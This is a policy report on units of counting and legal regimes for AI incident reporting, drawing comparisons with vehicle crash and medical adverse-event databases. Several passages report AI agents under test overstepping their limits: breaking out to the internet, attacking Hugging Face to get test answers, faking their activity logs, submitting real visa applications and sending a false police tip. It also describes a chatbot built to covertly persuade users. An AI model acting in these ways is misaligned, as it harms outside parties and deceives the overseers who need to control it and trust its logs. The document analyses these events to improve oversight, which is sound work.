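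The most common individual harms were to children's dignity and identity (475 incidents) and to their mental health (409). Sexualisation and sexual exploitation made up 447 incidents, a third of the total. The main cause was usually how people had deployed or governed the system (779 incidents), followed by misuse (297), the model's technical failures (196) and privacy failures (59). The researchers conclude that testing models is necessary but can't by itself anticipate the harms most often reported for children.

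The researchers didn't record whether each child had used the system that harmed them, so the data can't show how many had. They recommend that future work record this.

The researchers also warn against concluding that sexualisation is a bigger problem than dependency just because it produces more incidents, since dependency rarely leads to a reportable event. Only 79 incidents are labelled as addiction or compulsive use, and none as desensitisation. It is impossible to tell from these low counts whether such harms are rare or rarely reported.

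A slow harm that is recorded may be listed as a different kind of harm. In one incident, a 14-year-old died by suicide after months in a relationship with a chatbot on Character.AI. The researchers recorded the harm as loss of life and mentioned his reliance on the chatbot only under the cause, so the case is not counted among psychological harms. A teenager who became just as dependent but survived would probably not be recorded at all.

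### Does repeated exposure add up?

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested whether small influences add up to a large effect in political persuasion if they continue long enough, as the harm in the Character.AI case might suggest. They built a chatbot with the usual features of a commercial one, and registered voters in three US states spent four weeks getting used to it. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 of these voters to one of three groups for the next eight weeks.

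In one group, the chatbot secretly argued against each person's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of those groups also had a single, openly persuasive conversation at the end.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted support for a payment of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point in the intended direction, compared with 21 points for the one open conversation. The 95 percent confidence interval for the covert effect runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the true effect on this question could be zero. On a more sensitive scale combining three questions, the covert effect was 0.034 standard deviations, which was barely statistically significant, and the effect of the open conversation was 0.36.

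Most participants saw very little of the covert message. After five weeks, only a third had encountered any mention of basic income, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to encourage relevant conversations. Even then, 40 percent never encountered a mention. Participants averaged 3.0 conversations with a mention when the chatbot argued for basic income and 1.8 when it argued against it. The typical covert conversation had 54 words on the subject, while the open one had 212, so the eight weeks of covert conversations probably contained less argument in total than the single open conversation.

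But low exposure doesn't fully explain the result. For people who received a persuasive mention because of their group, Velez and colleagues estimated an effect of 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. They also used people's earlier chats to predict how many openings the chatbot would find. The third of people with the most predicted openings had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the third with the fewest, but their views moved no further. Weekly surveys didn't show a growing effect either.

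Some of the influence may have faded. The covert effect was 0.099 standard deviations among people who had a chance for the subject to come up in the day before the final survey, and 0.059 among those who had one in the week before. The researchers caution that these groups depend on what people did after the experiment began, so the comparison doesn't establish cause and effect.

The experiment is good evidence against measuring harm to a user by adding up exposures, at least for brief political remarks. It is much weaker evidence about someone who talks to the same chatbot for hours every night. OpenAI acknowledges that its safeguards can become less reliable in long interactions. An article on the MIT Media Lab website describes troubling findings about heavy users from a study the lab conducted with OpenAI, although some people at the company considered the study too small and poorly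 designed. Repetition could have a large effect on dependency even if it has very little effect on persuasion. Analysts therefore need evidence of how users changed as well as a count of their exposures.

### Small effects and people outside the log

Even a small effect can matter when many people use a system. If a chatbot shifted support for a policy by 1 percentage point among 10 million users, it would change the answers of about 100,000 people. Nobody could identify those people from individual records, because some people change their minds anyway. As with the extra refusals in Case D, the evidence comes from comparing groups.

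That comparison needs a large sample. The final survey had 2,566 participants and a margin of error of about 2.7 points either way. Narrowing the margin to 1 point would take roughly 19,000 participants, because it shrinks with the square root of the sample size. Velez and colleagues note that effects as small as theirs could matter in a close election.

They also suggest detecting covert persuasion without personal data, by having auditors regularly send a chatbot the same prompts and check whether its answers become more political. Company statistics can help show how often political subjects arise. The researchers cite Anthropic, which found that about 0.51 percent of US conversations with its chatbot Claude in the last week of September 2026 concerned elections or voting. This is a share of conversations, so it isn't comparable with OpenAI's shares of users. If people averaged ten conversations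 each, up to 5 percent of users could have had one about voting.

Detecting that a particular person is getting worse requires following that person, which test prompts can't do. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes safety summaries, short notes that carry information about possible danger from one conversation to the next. They help when a request looks harmless on its own but alarming in light of what the user said earlier. In difficult tests spanning several conversations, safe responses improved by 39 percent in cases involving suicide and self-harm and by 52 percent in those involving harm to others.

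Some people lose some privacy because OpenAI keeps notes on their most sensitive conversations, though it limits what the notes cover and how long it keeps them. The notes scored an average of 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, which suggests that some contain mistakes. A wrong note could make the chatbot unduly cautious with someone, and if a father and daughter share an account, a note about her could affect the chatbot's answers to him.

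Human review is more intrusive and can still come too late. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that can't keep up with the disturbing content in millions of messages. One person compared the work to reading people's diaries.

Alerting a parent also reveals something private, and the alerts may depend on a conversation history that a new account lacks. In October 2026, Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reported that testers had explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to parents without triggering an alert. OpenAI objected that linking accounts and activating alerts may take hours, and that much of the testing may have finished before the alerts were active. According to Geo News, Common Sense Media, the non-profit behind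 the tests, replied that some accounts had been linked long enough, and that alerts came only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. If so, a teenager could avoid alerts for weeks by opening a second account.

A company needs much less information to find out whether the same people show signs of distress every week. It could delete the text and keep only random identifiers and classifier results, which would be enough to tell whether the weekly example involves the same 1.2 million people or 62.4 million different ones. A list of the weeks in which someone seemed suicidal is still very sensitive, though. These records would also leave out people like the girls in Almendralejo, who had no account, so companies need a way for people who don't use their products to report harm.

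## Deployments and the incidents that companies must report by law

Some failures can be seen only by looking at a whole deployment. The hiring tool in Case D, for example, rejected applicants from one group more often than those from another, a pattern visible only in the totals. Badly chosen thresholds and faulty updates can be just as hard to detect from individual decisions.

Suppose a benefits office scores 100,000 claims for fraud risk, and 1,000 of them are fraudulent. With a strict threshold, the software flags 2,000 claims and catches 600 frauds. With a looser one, it flags 10,000 and catches 800. The looser threshold finds 200 more frauds but puts 7,800 more honest people under investigation. Each of those people had a fairly high score, so an official who reviews one file will see the software working as designed, and can't tell from that file how many honest people the office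 investigates for each extra fraud it catches.

A company can spot a faulty update more easily than a single user can, provided it can recognise errors at all. Suppose a chatbot answers 10,000 questions a day and an update doubles its error rate from 1 to 2 percent. Someone who asks 20 questions a day would see an error every two or three days instead of every five, and might never notice the change. The company's daily total would rise from about 100 errors to about 200, when chance alone typically moves it by about 10.

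### The Dutch childcare benefits case

Between 2005 and 2019, the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters. It often demanded back a whole year's childcare benefit over a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution. From 2013, a self-learning model gave applications a risk score, and officials checked those with the highest scores. The Dutch Data Protection Authority found in 2020 that the model had used applicants' nationality in a discriminatory way. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

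If the case is entered as one record, it counts the same in a database as the MyCity chatbot. That record can describe the shared causes, including the model, the harsh repayment rule and the officials who ignored warnings, but it doesn't show the scale unless someone adds the number of families.

One record per family would give tens of thousands of entries and show how debts built up in each household. But the tax authority also found suspects through group investigations of childcare agencies, and many families got into trouble before the model existed. A count of families would therefore overstate the model's effect. The family is also an unstable unit, because the Dutch government later set up separate compensation schemes for children and former partners, so one household could produce several claims.

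Keeping one record per decision would produce the most records. If the authority stopped a family's payments and demanded money back in each of three successive years, that family alone would account for six decisions and three risk scores. These records could help an investigator separate the harm done by the model from that done by the repayment rule. They would also make the scandal look more like ordinary administration than other units of record would. The country's highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing repayments case by case for years, and changed course only in October 2019.

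As in Case D, none of the three units reveals the discrimination unless the records include the characteristic that matters, which here is nationality.

### One fault in many deployments

Counting by deployment hides a different kind of failure, one shared by many organisations. Suppose 40 of the 100 organisations in the earlier example build their chatbots on the same model, and an update makes it misread dates, so that 3 April becomes 4 March. A clinic's patient misses an appointment, a hotel guest arrives to find no room, and a bank's customer pays a late fee. If each organisation receives three complaints, each sees a minor local problem. The 120 complaints have one cause, but a database sorted by industry would scatter them across healthcare, travel and finance. An analyst could connect them only if each record named the exact version of the underlying model.

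Something similar happened to Anthropic in 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes four cases in which models under test reached the open internet and acted on real systems. In one case, a model attacked a company's website in four runs. The same outside partner built the evaluations in all four cases. Depending on the unit, the count is one partner, four cases or at least seven runs. A list organised by model could make a shared problem look like four separate ones.

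Allmendinger and colleagues tested whether including component suppliers changes the results of an incident study. They compared incidents with companies' filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. For 1,901 incidents, they had filings from both before and after the incident. In 50.0 percent of these cases, the companies involved mentioned the relevant type of risk neither before nor after the incident.

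The main analysis linked each incident to the companies that provided or deployed the complete system. If a bank's chatbot ran on Google's model, the incident would be linked only to the bank. Including suppliers of components such as models added 53 incidents, reclassified two, and brought the undisclosed share to 50.1 percent.

This is reassuring about the study's main finding, but it doesn't show that shared faults are rare. The 53 extra incidents could have changed the share only slightly, to about 51 percent if none had matched a disclosed risk and about 49 percent if all had. The study also covers only companies registered with the SEC, so the test left out OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the most important model suppliers. OpenAI alone is linked to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet.

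The breadth of the risk categories made a much bigger difference. The researchers matched incidents to filings using 24 types of risk. With seven broader categories, the undisclosed share fell to 42 percent, and when any mention of harm from AI counted as disclosure, it fell to 26 percent. For harms to society such as disinformation, the undisclosed share fell from 98 percent to 58 percent and then to 33 percent. With the seven categories, a company that had warned about inaccurate chatbot answers would count as having warned about damage to the information available to the public.

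Investors also judge risks in relation to the whole company. Amazon had disclosed the relevant type of risk before only 8 of its 150 incidents, and Apple before 12 of 72. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that one incident may be too small to matter financially to such large companies. Companies reported fewer than 2 percent of the incidents in any filing, so getting a record of each event requires a law that makes companies report it.

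### Crash reports for automated vehicles

The United States has had such a rule for automated vehicles since 2021. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, requires the manufacturers, software developers and operators named in its order to report certain crashes. The order covers fully automated driving and driver-assistance systems that control both steering and speed. A crash may have to be reported if the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before it.

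Each report is one company's account of one crash. If a robotaxi hits a cyclist, the carmaker, the software developer and the fleet operator may each have to report it. If one of them later files an update, the public data could have four rows for one crash with one injured person. NHTSA includes identifiers that link updates to the original report and connect different companies' reports of the same crash. An analyst who ignores them will count some crashes more than once.

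Calculating a crash rate also requires mileage, which companies don't have to report under the order. Suppose Company A has 60 crashes in 30 million miles and Company B has 12 in 2 million. A has five times as many crashes, but its rate is 2 per million miles and B's is 6. With only 12 crashes, B's underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 10. If B's crashes had produced 24 reports and the analyst mistakenly counted each report as a crash, B's rate would appear to be 12.

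Changing which crashes companies must report can also change the count. In June 2025, NHTSA gave companies five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes, and introduced a $1,000 damage threshold for minor ones. The threshold could have reduced the number of minor crashes in the data that summer even if vehicles were driving no more safely than before.

A crash report can reveal a fault in the whole fleet. In October 2023, a car in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which hit her and then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its vehicles, as Allmendinger and colleagues note. The company's first reports to the regulator, NHTSA, recorded the crash but left out the dragging, which was the most important fact. Cruise later agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty.

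Because each record represents a crash, minor failures can't add up to a reportable incident. A fleet that repeatedly blocked ambulances without touching anything would produce no crash reports.

### Reporting under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has two reporting duties based on one definition. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, quotes Article 3(49), under which a serious incident is an "incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" that directly or indirectly leads to one of these outcomes:

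- a person's death or serious harm to their health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Companies have complained that many of these terms are vague.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to report serious incidents to the national market surveillance authority (Latham & Watkins, *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, 2025). According to the compliance guide *EU AI Act serious incident reporting*, they have at most 15 days after becoming aware of an incident, 10 days if someone has died, and 2 days for the most severe categories. This duty depends on the high-risk rules, which the Commission proposed delaying.

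Article 55, which took effect in August 2025, requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The Commission has published a template for these reports and said that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing. A voluntary Code of Practice adds deadlines of 2 to 15 days, including 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules since August 2026.

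Whether many small harms can add up to one serious incident may depend on the type of harm. For health, the definition refers to serious harm to "a person", so a thousand people with mild anxiety wouldn't obviously qualify. For property, the wording leaves it unclear whether 10,000 losses of €50 amount to serious harm. The clause on fundamental rights is more likely to cover cumulative harm, because a pattern of unequal treatment can break the law even when nobody can say which decisions were wrong. The hiring tool's decisions in Case D could therefore count together as one reportable incident.

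Article 73 also covers "widespread infringements", which A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* (2025) lists alongside serious incidents. These are, roughly, breaches of EU law that harm people's collective interests in several member states. The category is designed to count small harms together, but it would exclude a scandal like the Dutch one because the harm stayed within one country. Such a scandal could still count as a serious incident under the clause on fundamental rights, since the Act treats software that helps decide who gets public benefits as high-risk.

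The 15 days start when the provider becomes aware of the incident, which is a problem in practice when the harm is hard to notice. Unlike a car crash, unequal refusal rates become apparent only if someone compares the groups, so a provider that never does may never have anything to report.

### State laws in California and New York

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It applies to developers of frontier models, which the law defines by the amount of computing used to train them. They must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The text passed by the California Legislature covers four kinds of incident:

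- death or injury after someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), or alters or steals them
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

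Under the law, a catastrophic risk is a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in "a single incident". The law doesn't specify how to decide what counts as a single incident, though this can determine whether a developer has anything to report. For example, an AI agent acting without supervision might cheat two million people out of $600 each, for a total of $1.2 billion. The fraud passes the threshold if it counts as one incident, but if each victim's loss is a separate incident, the largest is only $600 and the developer has nothing to report.

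New York's RAISE Act takes effect at the start of 2027. The version that legislators first passed in 2025 also covered some events that only showed an increased risk of critical harm, such as a model acting without a user's request. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that the amended law uses essentially California's definition with a 72-hour deadline, and that an Illinois law, SB 315, does the same, also from the start of 2027.

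| Rule | Who reports, and to whom | Unit | Can small harms add up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHTSA's crash order | Named vehicle companies, to NHTSA | One company's account of one crash | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, to national authorities | An incident or malfunction of one system, or a widespread infringement | Yes, if the pattern breaks fundamental rights law or spans several countries; otherwise unclear |
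| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models, to the AI Office | A serious incident | Possibly, through fundamental rights |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers, to the Office of Emergency Services | A critical safety incident | Only if they count as a single incident |
| New York's RAISE Act (from 2027) | Large frontier developers, to a new state office | Essentially the same as in California | As in California |

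### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, disclosed that an automated attack had breached its systems. OpenAI then revealed that its models were responsible. During an internal security test, its agents had gained unauthorised access to the internet and attacked Hugging Face to get the test's answers. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that around 1,200 agents found a message board they were using to communicate and that 700 joined the attack. KQED adds that the attack involved more than 17,000 automated actions and, according to Bloomberg, three models.

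The event could therefore count as 1 attack, 3 models, 700 agents or 17,000 actions. None of these numbers matters under SB 53, whose criteria are deaths, injuries, the cost of the damage and certain kinds of deception. At a hearing in August, a state official said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Deception seems the closest match, because the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. But that category also requires a materially greater catastrophic risk and excludes behaviour that a test was designed to elicit.

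OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relies on Euronews reporting, reports that the Office found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient and asked for more information. Fischer and Presta describe this as an investigation.

Lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the attack. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that it was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Fischer and Presta think the definition arguably doesn't cover the attack, because it caused none of the four listed outcomes. The Commission has clarified that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance isn't binding. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, OpenAI filed no formal report about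 another security incident, known as RubyGems. A tally of EU reports could therefore include one of these events and omit the other because of how a company read the law.

California's tally would leave out both. Fischer and Presta found that no case of an AI agent breaking out of its test environment had clearly met the three states' definition. If officials had counted these breakouts from SB 53 reports in 2026, the total could have been zero, whether they counted by agent, model or attack.

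### One visa incident, two or twenty?

In October 2026, Anthropic told the US State Department that a model under test had submitted visa applications through the department's public website. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that the model was supposed to fill out a practice form, but when that form failed to load, the model found and used the real one. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that it submitted 20 incomplete applications, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them.

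There is a good case for counting the applications as one incident, because they all involved the same department and the same kind of mistake, and Anthropic disclosed them together. Under the AI Incident Database's rules, editors could treat them as one traceable episode, or record the first as an incident and the others as variants.

Counting two incidents makes clear that the failure came back after three months, which a safety team would want to know. A single entry dated May to August could look like one continuous problem. If Anthropic had noticed the application in May and fixed the problem, it might have prevented the other 19.

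A count of 20 visa applications accurately measures the burden on the State Department, which had to deal with each one, but it is a poor measure of severity. In July, another Anthropic model under test sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. One such tip could waste more of an investigator's time than 20 visa forms that nobody processes, yet counting submissions would make the visa case look 20 times as bad.

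Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the events by behaviour into four categories, one of which is submitting a sensitive form on a real website. The visa applications and the police tip probably both belong in that category, so the two cases could be recorded as one. The company considered the real-world impact minimal.

The most useful record would be one incident with two dated occurrences and 20 submissions, so that readers could count by incident, occurrence or submission. The record of the police tip also needs several dates, because the model sent the tip in July, Anthropic detected it in late September and the police heard about it in early October.

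The visa applications wouldn't meet California's threshold, because nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion. They fit better under voluntary guidance that three US agencies published in October. Hoefer reports that the guidance defines a control incident as an agent taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls, even if nobody outside the company is affected. A near miss is an event that fell short of a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

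The White House announced that AI companies must disclose incidents immediately. Curi and colleagues note that the announcement included no penalties or means of enforcement. It refers to "incidents involving their models" and does not specify whether Anthropic would have to send the government one notice or twenty.

### How much companies should have to report

Supporters of wider reporting point to how the public learned about the incidents of 2026. According to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI, the information came from independent researchers, government evaluators, the companies that had been hacked and disclosures by AI firms. The brief recommends that mandatory reporting cover near misses as well as incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also recommends independent investigations of the most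 serious cases and rules on which data developers must preserve.

Voluntary disclosure can be slow. According to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached its Medicare statistics portal, and then emailed a general public inbox. Google took nearly two months to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside lab's test, and did so only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

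Matias and Zhang (2026) make a different argument for wider reporting in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, a paper from the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University. They argue that a threshold based on computing power can't account for AI agents, whose risk depends on their autonomy, their tools and where people use them. Developers also can't observe what happens when other people run models whose weights are public. Matias and Zhang therefore want incident reporting to cover the whole supply chain. The clinic, the hotel and the bank could then each report misread dates that the model's developer never saw, but this would help only if their reports named the model and went to the same place.

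A spokesperson for California's Office of Emergency Services defended the state's narrower approach, telling Mission Local that the state never meant SB 53 to cover all cybersecurity incidents at AI companies. Under broader rules, a regulator may overlook an important report among thousands of trivial ones, and small companies may struggle with the paperwork. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* also warns that reporting can become a formality. SB 53 already requires large developers to send the state quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, even if nothing has changed.

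Wider reporting could also make companies less candid. Hoefer points out that a frank account of what engineers knew, and when, would help someone suing the company as much as someone trying to prevent the next failure. GovAI proposes trying out legal protection for companies that report early and openly.

The fear that reports would flood regulators is much more convincing for near misses and minor errors than for attacks on other organisations. Reports of the known breakouts of 2026 would hardly have overwhelmed a state office. Even OpenAI has proposed covering conduct that could bypass another party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The proposal would probably cover the attack on Hugging Face but not the visa applications. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom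 ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

For minor failures, the number of reports regulators must handle depends heavily on the unit. If the 100 organisations in Case A had to report every failed request, they would send about 1,000 reports. If they sent one summary per deployment each month, they would send 100 a month, and if they all used the same model, its developer could combine the summaries into one. But the organisations would still have to find the failures first, and few would have the resources to search through 481 million transcripts as Anthropic did.

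Summaries also need enough detail to be useful. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, lists how incident information is sorted among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. An official would have had no reason to pick out the form about a murder if Anthropic had sent the state a quarterly line reading "forms submitted in error: 21".

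## What medical event reporting shows about counting units

Medicine has decades of experience with bulk reports and with most of the other counting problems in AI incident data. Drug regulators count patients who had a suspected reaction, while device regulators count reports of events involving a device. Hospitals count harmful events and divide them by admissions or days of care.

### One patient, one case

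A drug regulator treats a report as a valid case only if it has an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, a suspected drug and an adverse event, which is something harmful that happened after the patient took the drug. A patient counts as identifiable if the report gives an age, a sex or a set of initials, which is enough to show that a real patient exists. Nobody has to prove that the drug caused the harm.

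The rule for drug databases excludes a statement such as "several people on this drug fainted", because nobody can tell how many cases it describes. If a doctor describes a woman of 70 and a man of 45 who fainted, the database records two cases. If one chatbot harmed ten people in the same way, the AI Incident Database could record one incident with nine variants, while a drug database's method would count ten cases.

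A case can include several drugs and several reactions, and analysts search for problems among the drug-reaction pairs. For example, a patient who took three drugs and then had a rash and a fever counts as one case but six pairs. The FDA, which regulates drugs and medical devices in the US, codes reactions with a standard medical dictionary called MedDRA so that the pairs are comparable.

The same case is often reported more than once. The patient, her doctor and her pharmacist may each report it, and the makers of all three drugs may pass it on. A case should keep one identifier as it is passed on, so that a follow-up report updates the existing entry. When identifiers are missing, analysts compare ages, dates, drugs and reactions. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre, which maintains the World Health Organization's global database of drug reports, uses software that scores pairs of records this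 way and gives more weight to matches on rare details. Two reports of a woman in her sixties probably describe the same person if both list the same rare blood disorder beginning on the same day, but probably not if they share only nausea.

### Finding a signal without knowing exposure

A database of cases doesn't show how many people took a drug without any trouble, so it can't give the risk of a reaction. Disproportionality analysis gets around this by comparing the reports about one drug with the reports about all the others. Suppose a database has 100,000 cases, and 1,000 of them involve a new blood pressure drug:

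| | Cases with liver injury | Cases without liver injury |
|---|---|---|
| New drug | a = 40 | b = 960 |
| All other drugs | c = 990 | d = 98,010 |

The reporting odds ratio (ROR) compares the odds that a case involves liver injury in the two rows:

ROR = (a ÷ b) ÷ (c ÷ d) = ad ÷ bc

The reporting odds ratio (ROR) here is 4.1. The 95 percent confidence interval is exp(ln ROR ± 1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d)), which runs from 3.0 to 5.7. Analysts commonly treat a result as a signal if there are at least three cases and the lower limit is above 1. A signal is a reason to investigate and doesn't prove that the drug damages the liver.

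The number of people who take the drug cancels out of the ratio. If twice as many people took it, or if its users reported every reaction twice as often, a and b would both double and the ratio would stay the same. But if news coverage led doctors to report only the liver injuries more often, the ratio would rise without any change in the drug.

The ratio also doesn't measure risk. If the manufacturer fixes an unrelated side effect and b falls from 960 to 480, the ratio doubles to about 8, although no more people have liver injuries than before.

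Duplicates can create or exaggerate a signal. If 20 of the 40 liver cases were copies of the other 20, the true ratio would be 2.1. If duplicates inflated all four cells equally, the ratio would be right but the confidence interval would be too narrow, which is another unit-of-analysis error.

Merging too much is at least as harmful. If editors combined the 40 patients into one incident and left the other cases alone, the ratio would fall to 0.1, and the data would look falsely reassuring. An AI collection that keeps one main record for each system and type of harm discards the counts this method needs. With one record per affected person, a regulator could check whether self-harm makes up an unusually large share of the complaints about one chatbot. Unlike Dai and colleagues' method, this check wouldn't require knowing who uses the chatbot, but it couldn't show which chatbot harms more people.

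### What a device report counts

MAUDE is the FDA's database of medical device reports. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and any malfunction that would probably cause one of these if it happened again, so a record can stand for a death or for a fault that hurt nobody. Importers and facilities such as hospitals have narrower duties. More than 95 percent of the reports come from manufacturers, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory specialists.

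The FDA planned to replace MAUDE with a single system for all the products it regulates by the end of May 2026. Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), a law firm's guide to the change, notes that companies' reporting duties stay the same.

As with drugs, one event can produce several reports. *Adverse events associated with basivertebral nerve radiofrequency ablation* examined 201 reports about a back pain treatment that uses heat to destroy a nerve in the spine. The researchers first removed reports with identical text, then read the rest to find different descriptions of the same event. This left 96 reports, so the raw count was more than twice the number of reported events.

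Summary reports cause the opposite error. For decades, the FDA let some manufacturers send quarterly spreadsheets instead of a separate report for each event. KFF Health News' *Hidden Harm* found that companies reported more than 480,000 injuries or malfunctions this way in 2017, in a database the public couldn't see. The FDA ended the programme in 2019.

*Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm people* (Kenner, 2026) reports that the practice continued through exemptions that the agency never made public. It also describes a study in *The BMJ* of these newer summaries. In 11 percent of them, the manufacturer wrongly stated that the report covered a single event, which hid nearly 12,000 events. In addition, 57 percent described an adverse event without identifying any problem with the device or its use.

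A summary with an accurate total and a clear description of the fault would lose much less information. The FDA's experience suggests that somebody has to check the total, because a reader who sees "1" has no reason to doubt it.

### AI-enabled devices in MAUDE

In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) examined how well this system works for machine-learning devices. They linked 823 such devices to 943 reports from 2010 to 2023, of which 857 described malfunctions, 84 injuries and 2 deaths. Both people who died used the same blood glucose monitor, but nothing suggested that the monitor was involved in either death.

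Two products, the glucose monitor and an instrument that identifies microbes, account for 594 of the reports, or 63 percent. The paper also states that fewer than five devices account for more than 98 percent, compared with about 85 percent for devices without AI. The 98 percent figure doesn't match the paper's table, where the four largest product categories contain 776 reports, or 82 percent. Even if the lower figure is right, a study of these reports mostly covers a handful of products.

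These products aren't necessarily the most dangerous. Babic and colleagues point out that the products' makers may be more diligent about reporting, and many of the glucose monitor's 275 reports describe users' mistakes, such as using expired test strips. A remote heart-monitoring platform had only two reports, but both described emergency alerts that never reached the right people.

The date of the event is also missing from 32 percent of the reports, and the location is missing from all of them, which makes it hard to tell whether two reports describe the same event. Among reports on devices in general, the date is missing from 22 percent and the location from 90 percent.

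*Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) counts 1,852 reports and 1,247 authorised AI devices by July 2025. The number of reports had nearly doubled, but more devices were on the market and the two teams collected their data differently, so the increase is weak evidence that the devices had become less safe.

Li and colleagues had a language model assign new codes to the reports without seeing the manufacturers' codes. The two sets of codes differed on whether an event was a death, an injury or a malfunction in only 119 of 1,841 reports. They differed far more often on the specific problem, which manufacturers choose from a list of 487 codes. Four people reviewed a sample of the reports where the codes differed and preferred the model's problem code 74 percent of the time, excluding ties.

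The recoding changed which problems looked common. Poor image quality, which might suggest faulty software, was the second most common problem under the manufacturers' codes. A defective component was second under the model's codes, because many of the reports described a broken ultrasound probe.

A report about an AI-enabled device may have nothing to do with its AI. In one case, a stroke patient who couldn't speak vomited and stopped breathing during an MRI scan, and resuscitation failed. According to the report, the head coil and the position of the camera staff used to watch the patient were to blame. The reviewers agreed that the manufacturer should have classified the event as a death, not an injury, but a count of deaths linked to AI devices would then include a death that the AI doesn't appear to have caused.

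Some researchers avoid the concentration problem by counting devices instead of reports. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found MAUDE reports for 52 of 903 AI devices, or 6 percent. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found a similar share, 5.2 percent, among devices cleared by July 2023. Counting devices keeps the glucose monitor from dominating the results, but the monitor, with 275 reports, then counts the same as the heart platform, with two.

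Counting by device also lets researchers check the reports against recalls. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of the 903 devices, and Ren and colleagues found no MAUDE report for 29 of these. Even after they added safety notices from 18 European countries, 22 recalled devices appeared in neither source. They matched reports by device and company name, so they may have missed some, but the absence of reports is still poor evidence that a device is safe.

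Of the 903 devices, 552 were eligible for summary reporting, which groups certain malfunctions together. Manufacturers recalled 6.7 percent of the eligible devices and 1.7 percent of the others. The difference became uncertain after the researchers accounted for other characteristics, but there is no sign that the FDA allows summaries only where problems are rare.

### Failures that don't fit on the form

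Better reporting wouldn't fix everything, because some AI failures are visible only across many patients. Babic and colleagues ask whether a device has malfunctioned if it gives a patient an 80 percent chance of having a disease and the patient turns out to be healthy. Nobody can tell from one patient, since about one in five patients who correctly receive that estimate will be healthy. If the device gives the same estimate to 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, it is badly miscalibrated, but no single patient's report would show this.

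Babic and colleagues describe several other problems that a report on one event can't capture well:

- The device becomes less accurate because its patients change, or because the relationship between their characteristics and the disease changes.
- It makes more errors for one age group, sex or ethnic group than for another.
- It gives very different results to two patients who are medically almost identical.
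- Doctors find it unhelpful and quietly stop using it.
- Doctors misread its output, for example because it gives the logarithm of the odds instead of a probability.

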